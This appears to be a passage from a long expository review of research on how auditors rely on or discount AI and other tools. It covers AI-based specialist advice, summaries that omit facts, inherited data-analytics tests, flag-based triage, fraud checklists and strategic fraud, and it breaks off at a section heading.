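Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with changing skill requirements*, suggest that auditors may protect their self-esteem by dismissing advice that relies on AI. Audit firms are urging their staff to learn data analytics and AI, and people who built a career on accounting knowledge may take this as a judgment on them.

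*What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (2026) reports an experiment in which highly experienced auditors ranked their own professional skills. They mostly put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their strongest skills and others about their weakest. Afterward, they considered an audit case that, as far as they knew, was unrelated to the writing. The client in the case wanted to use an aggressive discount rate, the rate that converts expected future cash into a value today. A valuation specialist raised the same objection to the rate in every version of the case, but had relied more heavily on AI in some versions than in others.

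Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to the specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI, and thought the specialist was less competent. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice in this way.

A second experiment in *Study* (Moone, 2026) added a neutral group, who wrote about what they had seen on the way to work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-based advice more weight than this group did. The researchers suspect that many auditors already feel inadequate about AI before anyone asks them to write about it. The experiments took place in person and on paper, at Dutch audit firms and training events, so distraction is less likely to explain the results.

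In these experiments the adviser was a person, a specialist colleague. The auditors gave the specialist's advice less weight if the specialist had used AI, although the qualifications and conclusion were the same. Doubts about the software could explain that discount, but they can't easily explain why it disappeared after the auditors wrote about their own strengths, which gave them no new information about the software. A general boost in confidence doesn't explain it well either, because it should have raised the weight of the specialist's advice with or without AI and left the gap in place.

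### When more reliance is an improvement

Peecher and colleagues conclude that the defensive auditors were less skeptical because they accepted more of management's aggressive estimate. This is fair for their case, where the advice was good. But writing about analytical skills gives an auditor no new information about whether a specialist's AI is right, so the exercise might increase reliance on bad advice just as much. These experiments did not test that.

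A simplified version of the bank case shows what is at stake. Suppose that either the warning is right and the correct adjustment is $28 million, or the bank is right and the correct adjustment is zero. A remedy persuades auditors to treat the AI like a human specialist, so they propose $19.8 million instead of $11.2 million. If the warning is right, they are now $8.6 million closer to the truth. If it is wrong, they are $8.6 million further away. With *p* as the probability that the warning is right, the average improvement in millions of dollars is

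8.6*p* − 8.6(1 − *p*) = 8.6(2*p* − 1).

This is positive only if the warning is right more than half the time. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, the average error falls by $6.9 million, but with one that is right 30% of the time, it rises by $3.4 million. An audit firm may care more about overstated profits than understated ones. If an overstatement does twice as much harm as an understatement, the remedy is worthwhile when the warning is right more than a third of the time.

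The auditors in the bank case may have been roughly estimating *p* themselves. They read in the case materials that the AI was as reliable as the specialists, but they reported more concern about its expertise than about the specialists'. That concern is reasonable for an unfamiliar system, and a firm that wants to reduce it could show its auditors how often the system has been right. A longer memo is also more useful than a flattering description, because auditors can check its contents.

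### Cadets and civilians

Most of these studies measure only one of the two mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured both. Its participants were 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public in nine countries, who were of similar age and had attended university. They had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

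In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials where the advice was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimate rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. The two groups failed to follow correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that over-reliance and aversion are separate problems, and that reducing one does not automatically reduce the other.

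The figures for correct advice probably exaggerate people's resistance to it. The 702 members of the public did five easy rounds each, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice, or roughly 1,580 trials. The researchers count 1,592, so they seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, participants who answered correctly and kept their answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected correct advice.

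Neither the cadets nor the public trusted people more than machines. Cadets changed their answer 6.5% of the time after hearing from an AI and 6.1% of the time after hearing from a human. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Participants were reluctant to change an answer they had already given, whether the advice came from an AI or a human, so this is not algorithm aversion as the auditing studies define it.

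The cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. West Point's training might explain the difference, but the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets were much better at the task, with 77% right in practice against 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. The cadets were still better at resisting wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, neither of which predicted who would be misled.

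### How both mistakes can happen

Automation bias and algorithm aversion would contradict each other only if both came from a general level of trust in machines. Automation bias is largely a failure to look for evidence. In the bank case, all the auditors had both sides' reports and little left to look for, so the experiment measured how they weighed the evidence. The same auditor could skip reading a lease because software has already read it, then discount the software's estimate of loan losses because the bank has respectable market data. The fact-checkers who tried less hard when an AI was confident, yet gave its predictions too little weight, made both mistakes in a single task.

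Auditors may discount a tool's warning partly to avoid trouble. A reassuring result lets them finish, while one that contradicts the client means an argument. This fits Peters's finding that auditors were less skeptical of a tool's completed work than of a colleague's. But the auditors whose bank had used subjective inputs faced the same argument, and they hardly discounted the AI. Swinney's auditors and the Greek teachers even deferred more to a machine when its verdict was harsh. The bank's auditors also seem to have needed a good reason to side with the client, and they had one when the bank had used objective data.

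Auditors in the bank case thought management would be harder to convince with evidence from the AI than with evidence from human specialists, so they may also have discounted the AI's evidence with the negotiation in mind. They had some grounds for this belief, since research described by Goizueta Business School found that financial managers' willingness to rely on AI-based audit adjustments depends on whether their own company uses AI. But the discount remained when Commerford and colleagues controlled for the belief.

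Auditors who trust a tool too much could come to trust it too little after seeing it fail. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) had people value a house with advice from a real estate agent or an algorithm. Learning that the adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate made people rely more on the agent. It also made them rely more on the algorithm when deciding whether to sell, but the increase was smaller when they had to report the value on a loan application, where they could expect someone to question it. The researchers also cite an experiment in which auditors who heard second-hand about specialists' errors discounted an AI system more than human specialists. An audit team could therefore accept a tool's output for years and then ignore its correct warnings after one well-known failure. Reactions to errors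 can't explain the original bank result, because those auditors had not seen the AI make a mistake.

The evidence on expertise is mixed. The experienced auditors who felt weak in digital skills discounted AI-based advice, and the Greek teachers who were confident with technology deferred to a harsh AI grade. Both results suggest that people rely more on AI when they feel comfortable with technology. But the cadets, who knew more about AI than the public, were harder to mislead.

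Of these explanations, threat to professional identity has the best experimental support, because the researchers randomly assigned what the auditors wrote about. But it fits the bank case poorly, because those auditors had only about four years of experience to defend, and a threat to their identity should have made them discount the AI regardless of which inputs the bank had used.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary whether the adviser is human or AI, whether the advice supports or contradicts the client, and whether the advice is right. That makes eight groups. A study with as many auditors as the bank study would have about 21 in each group, too few to detect anything but large differences.

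## Checking from a summary or from someone else's test

The auditors in the bank case had both sides' reports, but a reviewer higher up in an audit often has much less. Suppose a junior auditor writes to 60 customers, gets 57 replies, and records that all 57 matched the ledger, without noticing that three came from the same email address. The record is true, but it gives the senior auditor no reason to check the email addresses.

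When a tool fails to flag an item, the item is still on the list, where the auditor could open it. A summary replaces the item, so to find the problem, the senior auditor would have to go back to the replies without any particular reason to do so.

In an audit, facts can be lost at several handovers. In the usual chain, described by Kent, Arnold and Schmee, workpapers go from staff to a senior, then to a manager, and then to a partner. If each of the three handovers preserves 90% of the facts that matter, about 73% (0.9³) reach the partner. Red flags are more likely to be lost, because many consist of two facts that look harmless separately. If each fact has a 73% chance of reaching the partner, and the chances are independent, both arrive only 53% of the time. These numbers are invented, and a good junior will pass on important facts more reliably than trivial ones, but only after seeing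 why they are important.

### What reviewers do with a colleague's memo

Research on how auditors review workpapers is much older than language models, and people wrote the memos and summaries in the studies described here. The studies therefore show what can go wrong with summaries in general, but not whether AI-written ones are better or worse.

The person who writes an audit file has usually already made up their mind. *Evidence, Memory, and Causal Order in a Complex Audit Decision Task* (1998) reports two experiments in which auditors judged whether a client might be unable to stay in business. A senior auditor made an initial decision and then documented the evidence, and a partner used that documentation to make the final decision. The seniors' decisions biased which evidence they later recognized, and the order in which they arranged the evidence affected what the partners decided.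 Ricchiute (1999), in *The effect of audit seniors' decisions on working paper documentation*, also examined how a senior's decision can influence the partner through the workpapers. If the senior's decision shapes the file, the partner's decision is only partly independent of it.

Reviewers do resist slanted summaries to some extent. Tan and Yip-Ow (2001), in *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions*, had auditors review a memo about a client's major customer. The memo's writer had concluded either that the customer would pay its debt or that it wouldn't. One version of the memo set out the evidence neutrally, while the other emphasized the evidence for the writer's conclusion and played down the rest. Reviewers relied less on the conclusion when the memo was slanted, so they seem to have noticed the slant and allowed for it.

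This result is reassuring about memos that argue too hard, but less so about memos that leave something out. Evidence that a writer plays down is still on the page, where a reader can wonder why it gets so little space. The result also means that readers rely more on neutral memos, which can still omit a crucial fact. Language models tend to write summaries in an even tone, so readers may rely more on those too, though the experiment didn't test this.

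Reviewers may not be able to correct for a bias even when they know about it. Bloomberg BNA describes an online study of 119 managers and senior managers from two of the largest audit firms, with nine years' experience on average. They all received the same background information and reviewed a hypothetical senior auditor's judgments about a client's inventory. Some read that this auditor had found the client's controller, who runs its accounting, "extremely pleasant", while others read that the auditor had found the controller "extremely unpleasant, arrogant and condescending". This irrelevant detail could lead to widely different recommendations.

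The reviewers probably knew that a colleague's feelings about a client could distort the colleague's judgment. In a supplementary experiment described in Accounting Today's *Audit Reviews Don’t Make Up for Personal Biases*, 38 of 40 seasoned auditors saw at least some chance of this, and 27 put the chance at 50% or more. The researchers suggest an "ironic rebound" as the explanation: to ignore something, people have to keep watching for it, which keeps it in mind. A simpler possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer may suspect that a colleague's conclusion is too generous without knowing by how much, and then adjust it too little. A reviewer who had first formed a view from the evidence would have something to compare that conclusion with.

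*The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos* (Agoglia, Kida and Hanno, 2003) found that trying to solve this by requiring memos to give both sides can backfire. Auditors evaluated a company's control environment, the general conditions that make fraud harder or easier, in a case based on a real client that had suffered fraud. Some wrote a memo supporting their conclusion, some wrote a balanced memo, and others wrote a component memo, which gave the important positive and negative evidence on each part of the task in turn. Auditors who wrote an unrestricted component memo thought the controls were more likely to prevent fraud than the other two groups did. The type of memo could also affect its reviewers' judgments.

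Agoglia and colleagues think this happened because the evidence was mostly positive, so auditors who worked through it part by part gave more of their attention to good news. Suppose a company has 40 strengths and 10 weaknesses. A ten-point memo could list five of each, or it could cover them in proportion and list eight strengths and two weaknesses. The proportional memo describes the company more faithfully, but it's less useful for finding fraud, because managers can be stealing from a company that has far more strengths than weaknesses.

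Preparers also respond to how their work will be reviewed. Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2006), in *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation*, found that the mode of review influenced what preparers documented, and through that the reviewer's judgment. A firm that moves its reviews on screen may therefore change what preparers document as well as how reviewers read it.

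### Source documents and the search for trouble

Original documents may not help a reviewer who looks only for evidence that confirms the existing answer. Ricchiute (2010), in *Evidence Complexity and Information Search in the Decision to Restate*, tested this with auditors investigating whether a client should correct accounts that their own firm had already approved. Some got summaries of the evidence, and others got detailed material like the memos, emails, letters and analyses in a real file. Ricchiute recorded which evidence they preferred to look at first.

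| Material | With few items, auditors first sought | With many items, auditors first sought |
|---|---|---|
| Summarized statements | Evidence against the original accounting | Evidence for the original accounting |
| Detailed documents | Evidence against the original accounting | Evidence against the original accounting |

The auditors turned first to reassuring evidence only when they had many summaries. Condensing a large audit file into short statements creates that situation. In a second experiment, auditors thought a document conflicted more with the original accounting when it included notes added later. A summary could easily omit such notes.

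This evidence is limited because the experiment measured what auditors looked for first, not whether they found the error. The auditors were also investigating a possible mistake, so they had more reason to expect trouble than someone doing a routine review.

Notre Dame Business' *To Restate or Not Restate* (2011) summarizes the study for general readers. It reports that auditors with summaries looked for confirming evidence and auditors with complex documents looked for disconfirming evidence, but leaves out that auditors with only a few summaries also looked for disconfirming evidence. Someone who didn't know about this third condition could quickly check the article and find nothing wrong.

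### A test that somebody else built

Auditors also use tests that someone else built. Audit data analytics, which use software to look for patterns or inconsistencies in a company's data, take many hours to set up, and the person who builds one may then hand it to a colleague or leave the firm. The person who takes it over may treat the result differently than the builder would, even with all the data.

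An older experiment gives one reason to expect this. Rau and Moser (1999), in *Does performing other audit tasks affect going-concern judgments?*, gave senior auditors the same information about a client but varied which audit task they personally performed. The evidence from that task had more influence on their later judgment of whether the client could stay in business. Doing the work oneself can also mislead, since a senior who happened to test the healthiest part of the company would come away too optimistic.

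Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023) studied inherited tests directly in *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*. They asked 173 auditors in the Netherlands, with an average of 4.5 years' experience, to judge whether a company's reported sales were reasonable. Five charts compared sales with five years of other data. Four were consistent with the reported growth, but the fifth showed a sharp fall in nonfinancial measures such as employee numbers and the square footage of the company's facilities. This was a red flag for fraud, because a company that reports more sales while it shrinks may be inventing them.

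One group "developed" the charts. They wrote down what data they would use, how many years of it they would collect and from where, and then read that they had spent many hours on the work. They also made one chart, which didn't contain the red flag. Another group was told that Sam, a colleague, had developed the charts. A third group was told the same and also got a memo from Sam listing the hours spent choosing and collecting the data, checking its reliability and creating the charts. The last group had no charts, only the underlying data. Everyone who got charts saw the same five, and all the auditors worked with the budget nearly spent and a deadline approaching.

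The researchers recorded whether auditors called for more testing and, separately, whether they acted on the red flag itself by testing those measures, asking management about them or telling their own manager. The group sizes below follow from the paper's statistical tests.

| Group | Auditors | Called for more testing | Acted on the red flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed the charts | 35 | 54% | 37% |
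| Inherited them | 34 | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited them with a memo | 70 | 34% | 47% |
| Had no charts | 34 | No significant difference from inheriting | 53% |

Auditors who inherited the charts called for more testing about half as often as those who had developed them. This is the strongest evidence that inheriting a test matters. Auditors who inherited the charts also acted on the red flag less often, but that difference is weaker and chance could more easily explain it.

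The memo group's higher rate of calling for more testing, 34% against 26%, could easily be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the rise from 21% to 47% in action on the red flag, which is the better evidence that the memo worked. North Carolina State University's press release, *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, omits that second result and calls the memo group's 34% "substantially better". It also merges the two measures by describing the 54% as auditors who called for more work and went to their boss or the client.

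Auditors without charts acted on the red flag more than twice as often as auditors who inherited charts, so on this measure an inherited tool was worse than no tool. Those without charts also spent 42% more time on the data and opened the raw figures 73% more often than auditors who had developed the charts. The charts saved time, but auditors who had them were as willing to act as those without only if they thought of the charts as their own work.

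### Why people act less on an inherited test

Li and colleagues attribute the result to psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine". People can develop this feeling by controlling a thing, knowing it intimately or putting effort into it. Someone who feels that a test is theirs also feels responsible for its results.

Auditors who had developed the charts rated their ownership at 4.74 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 3.63 for those who inherited them. The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of developing the charts on calling for more tests passed through ownership. They multiplied the effect of developing the charts on ownership by the association between ownership and calling for more tests. The product was 0.16, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.38. The interval excludes zero, so the data fit the explanation that ownership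 accounts for some of the effect.

They don't establish it, though, because auditors rated their feeling of ownership after the task, as in the Greek study, so deciding to pursue the red flag could have caused that feeling. Planning the charts could also have helped apart from any feeling of ownership. Eleven of the auditors who developed them had suggested using nonfinancial data before they saw any, which may have made them take the fall in those figures more seriously.

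The evidence that ownership explains the memo's effect is weaker. The abstract of the published paper attributes both effects to ownership, but in the 2023 version, the estimated effect of the memo through ownership was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. An effect through ownership appeared only when the researchers took empathy into account. Among auditors who scored high on empathy, 55% of those with the memo acted on the red flag, against 11% of those without it. Among the rest, the figures were 38% and 33%. Reading about Sam's long hours may have made the more empathetic auditors care about the work, but these groups are too small to justify choosing reviewers by empathy score.

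The auditors who inherited the charts apparently noticed the red flag. When the researchers asked afterward whether any of the data had seemed inconsistent, all the groups mentioned it about equally often. The groups had also been equally confident that the charts were reliable. Inheriting the charts therefore mostly reduced skeptical action, although the direct question may have led some auditors to recall a problem they had barely registered at the time.

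A remedy should therefore give auditors like these a reason to treat the problem as theirs to pursue. A clearer chart or a more prominent warning helps people who haven't seen a problem, and these auditors had already seen it. Li and colleagues expect the same effect with AI tools, which auditors will mostly get from a central team, but nobody in this experiment used one. They also point out that AI could encourage follow-up by screening out false alarms.

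### What language models leave out

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), lists five kinds of faulty language model output in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026): invented facts, distortions, faulty reasoning, inconsistencies and omissions. It defines omissions as the absence of information that should be there. The other four all leave something on the page for a reader to question.

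A model can lose information because it can take in only so much text at once and gives uneven attention to what it does take in. The user's instructions can also cause this. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks a tool to summarize a complex document without further instructions. The tool may then shorten every part by a similar amount, although some parts matter much more to the audit. Similarly, the component memo covered everything evenly and so gave little space to the bad news.

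A narrower instruction has the opposite risk, that the model will leave out something serious. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked to report all clinically significant findings, four models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it 8% of the time, GPT-4o mini 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 53%.

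The models could clearly recognize these dangers, because the same models reported them under the broader instruction. One could object that they were only following the user's instructions. Shin replies that so were the people in the classic experiments on inattention, such as the observers who missed a person in a gorilla suit while counting basketball passes. The reason for the omission hardly matters to a reviewer, because the report doesn't mention the collapsed lung either way.

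We can't assume the gap is the same size in audits, because these scenarios were short and artificial, while an audit tool has to condense long documents. Newer models than these four are also now available. Across all seven models Shin tested, the gap ranged from minimal to complete, and one flagship model reliably reported dangers that nobody had asked about. The gap didn't shrink steadily as models got bigger, so a firm can't rely on a bigger model to solve the problem. In a smaller test of 24 scenarios, a separate check with an open-ended instruction recovered every missing finding.

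Shin measured models, and a reader who has the source might still catch what the models leave out, but some research on doctors gives reason for doubt. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity after being asked to rule out a melanoma. If the auditor and the tool are working on the same narrow question, they may overlook the same things. Shin also cites an experiment in which physicians who got inaccurate advice on chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse than those who got accurate advice, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. That comparison doesn't show how they would have done with no advice, but it suggests that the label is not the main problem.

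### A year of board minutes

Board minutes record what a company's directors discussed and decided, and auditors read them for anything that might affect the accounts. The minutes are long and mostly irrelevant to the audit, so they are an obvious thing to give to an AI tool.

Suppose a company's board met 12 times in a year and produced 200 pages of minutes. In March, at the end of a discussion about a new warehouse, the directors agreed to guarantee a supplier's bank loan, which the minutes record in half a sentence. In September, they heard that the supplier was behind on its payments. The company may now have to repay the supplier's loan, and its accounts may need to show this.

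The guarantee could be lost before the tool starts reading, if the client uploads only 11 sets of minutes or the scan of the March pages is illegible. A summary of the remaining meetings would read just as smoothly. To catch this, the auditor needs a list of meetings from a source other than the upload, such as the company's calendar.

The auditor's instruction can also cause the tool to leave out important facts. If the auditor asks only for a summary, the tool may reduce March to a paragraph about a warehouse. If the auditor asks for any lawsuits, it may skip the guarantee because a guarantee isn't a lawsuit. The auditor therefore has to decide what kinds of facts matter and also ask for anything else that could affect the accounts.

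The tool could then mention the guarantee but omit the news from September, which would make the guarantee seem unlikely to cost anything. It could also write that the board agreed to "support" the supplier, which sounds like a friendly gesture. The FRC would class this wording as a distortion, and an auditor who looked up the original sentence would catch it.

Checking the summary's sentences against the minutes doesn't catch the omission. Suppose the summary has 40 statements, each linked to a page of the minutes, and the auditor follows every link and finds all 40 correct. If the minutes contain 50 facts that matter to the audit and the summary gives 40 of them, its accuracy is 100% and its coverage is 80%. Following the links tests only accuracy, because none of them leads to the half sentence in March.

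Auditors face this problem when they check sales. They look for invented sales by tracing ledger entries to shipping records, and for missing sales by tracing shipping records to the ledger. To find omissions in a summary, a checker likewise has to start with the minutes and look for their contents in the summary.

*How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?* similarly argues that if a weakness in a company's controls causes managers to leave something out of an estimate, testing within their process won't reveal it, however large the sample. The paper also cites psychological research in which over 20% of people chose a biased source of evidence even after learning that it was biased.

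Reading all 200 pages would solve the problem but save no time. The auditor could instead pick three of the 12 meetings at random, read those minutes in full before seeing the summary, and note what it ought to contain. If the tool has left something important out of just one meeting, the chance of having picked that meeting is 3 in 12, or 25%. If it has done so in three meetings, the chance of picking at least one of them is

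1 − (9/12 × 8/11 × 7/10) ≈ 62%.

A random sample can therefore reasonably be used to discover that a tool makes frequent errors, but it may easily miss a single guarantee. To find one, the auditor would do better to read the minutes of meetings where the directors discussed borrowing or major suppliers, and to search the full text of all the minutes for words such as "guarantee" and "indemnity". The search finds only the risks that the auditor has thought of. The auditor can also ask the company's banks about guarantees, which is slower but doesn't depend on the minutes.

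The way the auditor writes the workpaper can also hide the omission. If it says that the team reviewed the board minutes and found nothing of note, the senior auditor will assume that somebody read all 200 pages. The workpaper should list which meetings' minutes a person read in full and which the team knows only from the summary.

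## Checking only what a tool flags

The auditor could read all 200 pages of the board minutes in a free day, but nobody can examine every sale of a large company, so auditors have always had to choose which items to check. Triage means using a tool to select those items, or to set how closely a person looks at each one.

Suppose a company has 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are wrong, and software flags 500, including 80 of the wrong ones. An auditor with time to examine 500 transactions would come across about 5 errors in a random sample and 80 among the flagged ones. This is a strong argument for using the flags to choose what to check, even if the auditor never examines an unflagged transaction.

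But triage also changes how often a person can expect to find an error. Across the whole company, 1% of transactions are wrong. In the flagged pile the share is 16%, and in the unflagged pile it is 0.21%, or one in 475. If a better tool caught 95 of the 100 errors with the same number of flags, only one unflagged transaction in 1,900 would be wrong. So the better the tool, the less an auditor gains from checking the unflagged pile, and the fewer chances the auditor has to learn what kinds of errors the tool misses.

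### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

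Some of those misses were probably slips of the finger by people who had got used to answering "no". In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), most of the effect disappeared when volunteers could correct their previous answer. But the effect also appears among professionals doing careful work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary workload, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where half showed cancer.

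The 0.21% rate in an auditor's unflagged pile would be well below the lowest rate that Wolfe and colleagues tested. If auditors respond as Wolfe's participants did, their conditional detection rate (the share of the tool's misses that they find) would fall even if they trusted the tool no more than before.

Auditors have some reason to focus on what a tool flags. Suppose half of all wrong transactions and 5% of correct ones have an unusual invoice number, whether or not the tool flags them. A flagged transaction with an unusual number then has a 66% chance of being wrong, and an unflagged one has a 2% chance. An auditor who follows up only the first is responding to a real difference in risk, though whether a 2% chance is worth following up depends on how much the error would cost.

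Expectations about risk have a similar effect in audits. *Fraud risk assessments and auditors’ professional skepticism* describes an experiment in which professional auditors began their fieldwork with different beliefs about a client. Those predisposed to a low assessment of fraud risk were less skeptical than a control group given no information about the risk, and the control group was less skeptical than those predisposed to a moderate or high assessment. Among senior auditors, however, those predisposed to a high assessment did not differ from the control group. The experiment did not involve a tool, but the absence of a flag is also a kind of low risk assessment, and auditors may well react to it in the same way.

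### When most flags are false alarms

In the example, 420 of the 500 flags are false alarms. About one auditor in six would find nothing wrong in the first ten flagged transactions (0.84¹⁰ ≈ 17%) and could easily conclude that the software is useless.

Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) tested how practicing auditors respond to red flags from data analytics with different rates of false alarms. The auditors were less skeptical when following up the flags if the false-alarm rate was higher. Not pursuing a problem that the tool has flagged is a different failure from ignoring the items it didn't flag.

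A firm that wants to miss fewer errors can make its tool more sensitive, but this adds false alarms. The figures below are invented.

| | Selective setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions flagged | 500 | 1,500 |
| Errors among them | 80 (16%) | 95 (6.3%) |
| Errors among the rest | 20 (0.21%) | 5 (0.06%) |
| Errors found if auditors catch 90% of those flagged | 72 | 86 |
| Errors found if auditors catch 60% of those flagged | 48 | 57 |

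If auditors stay equally alert, the sensitive setting is better in both cases. But if the extra false alarms reduce the share of flagged errors they recognize from 90% to 60%, they find 57 errors instead of 72 and have three times as many flags to check. A vendor who reports only that the sensitive setting catches 95% of errors leaves out how many of those errors auditors will recognize.

Following up a flag is also harder to justify when most flags have an innocent explanation. Joseph Brazel, one of the researchers, told NC State that supervisors should expect several false positives for every investigation that finds fraud. At a 16% success rate, a firm that praises only successful investigations would praise fewer than two in ten, even though the auditor has to do the work for all ten. In an NC State announcement of related research (2021), Brazel said that where auditors don't feel supported,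 the workplace "essentially trains them to avoid investigating potential problems".

Barr-Pulliam and colleagues therefore also tested consistent rewards, which auditors get for appropriate skepticism whether or not it turns up a misstatement. These rewards reduced the effect of false alarms. This suggests that auditors dismiss flags at least partly because pursuing them may go unrewarded, and that explaining the tool more accurately wouldn't change that.

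### Checklists of warning signs

Long before AI, audit firms gave their staff checklists of red flags for fraud, such as heavy debt or a weak board of directors. These checklists list the facts about a client that matter so that nobody overlooks one, though they don't sort transactions.

Experiments have found that checking only what a tool flags can make auditors less worried about a fraudulent client. Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* describes a 1989 study in which Pincus gave some auditors a red-flag questionnaire. Auditors who used it rated the risk lower than those who didn't when the case involved fraud, but it had no significant effect on their ratings when there was no fraud.

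Pincus suspected that auditors without the questionnaire concentrated on bad signs, while those with it considered a more balanced set of good, neutral and bad ones. If a questionnaire lists 40 warning signs and a fraudulent company shows 5 of them, the auditor ticks "no" 35 times. Memos that cover a client's strengths and weaknesses in proportion have much the same problem.

Wood offers another explanation, the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken the influence of relevant ones. Someone judging whether a company is fraudulent may compare it with a mental picture of a typical fraud and count every mismatch as reassuring. A client's staff holiday schedule has nothing to do with fraud, but because it isn't part of that picture, it makes the client look a little safer. A checklist could strengthen this habit by supplying the picture.

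To test this, Wood had 140 audit seniors, averaging about three years' experience, assess the fraud risk at a fictional publisher of college textbooks. Some got only relevant facts, and others also got irrelevant ones. The irrelevant facts lowered the risk ratings more among auditors with a checklist than among those without one, even when the case contained strong signs of fraud. Each of the eight groups had only about 17 or 18 people, and an auditor who gave a lower rating might still have caught the fraud.

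Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case based on a real fraud that the SEC had pursued, and asked them to rate the risk and plan the tests. Auditors with a standard checklist again gave lower risk ratings than those without one. Separately, some auditors received a standard audit program, a ready-made list of tests. By the standards of an expert panel, these auditors planned less effective tests for fraud than those who planned without one, and they were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist.

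Auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan more effective tests either, but they were more eager to consult a specialist. A warning can therefore be useful without improving the auditor's own work, provided it leads the auditor to consult someone who knows what to do.

These aids were fixed lists that auditors had to fill in themselves. Modern software can search the records and combine many weak signs, so it could find a fraud that no checklist would. But it would still present signs that someone thought worth looking for, and an auditor could still read a mostly clean result as evidence that nothing is wrong.

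### An opponent who knows what gets checked

The discussion so far covers errors whose location doesn't depend on where auditors look. A manager who commits fraud, however, can choose which account to put it in, and will prefer one that the auditors hardly look at.

This is a weakness of risk-based auditing, the usual approach, in which auditors spend most of their time on the accounts most likely to be wrong. *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity* (Bowlin, 2011) studied this weakness using a game. Some participants played auditors, who divided their resources among several accounts, and others played managers, who could misstate those accounts. The auditors favored the accounts where honest errors were likely. The managers took advantage of this and misstated the low-risk accounts more often than the high-risk ones.

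As a remedy, Bowlin asked some auditors to predict what managers expected them to check and how managers would respond. These auditors devoted more resources to the low-risk accounts. In a similar game, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?* found that prompted auditors used more resources overall and devoted the increase almost entirely to low-risk accounts, whether their budget was large or small. In practice, the extra work would cost money.

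A firm with a fixed budget can find more honest errors by concentrating on high-risk accounts, but it may then miss more fraud. Suppose an auditor can examine only one of two accounts closely, and that a close look always finds a misstatement. Honest errors occur in the high-risk account at 8% of clients and in the low-risk account at 2%. An auditor who picks the high-risk account 90% of the time finds honest errors at 7.4% of clients (0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 2%), while one who chooses by coin toss finds them at 5%. But a dishonest manager who knows the auditor's habits hides fraud in the low-risk account, where the auditor who favors the high-risk account finds it 10% of the time and the one who tosses a coin finds it 50% of the time.

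Let *f* be the share of clients with such a manager. The coin toss catches 2.4 percentage points fewer honest errors and 40*f* points more frauds, so it is better when *f* is above 6%. If one fraud does as much harm as ten honest errors, the threshold drops to 0.6%.

The same reasoning applies to a tool that flags transactions. Software could be easier to exploit than a human auditor, because its rules may stay the same from year to year and from client to client. A finance director who notices that the auditors never ask about payments below $5,000 can split a large payment into many small ones. The unflagged transactions would then contain more fraud than we would expect from the tool's past record.

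Prompts are a limited remedy because auditors can follow them as mechanically as a checklist. *Audit plans and fraud risk* describes an experiment in which auditors could revise last year's plan for a client that showed signs of fraud. When the case included a prompt to try an unconventional plan, auditors deciding for themselves adopted it without regard to the underlying risk. Without the prompt, they repeated last year's plan. Bowlin's prompt may be less prone to this because it directs auditors' attention to the manager and doesn't give them a plan, though auditors in a game also have little else to think about.

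Telling managers that auditors may make unexpected checks could itself be useful. The University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* reports later research in which signaling that an audit would be strategic could deter fraud without extra procedures. Presumably this works only if managers learn that auditors will look in unlikely places, but not which ones.

### When a tool should decide alone

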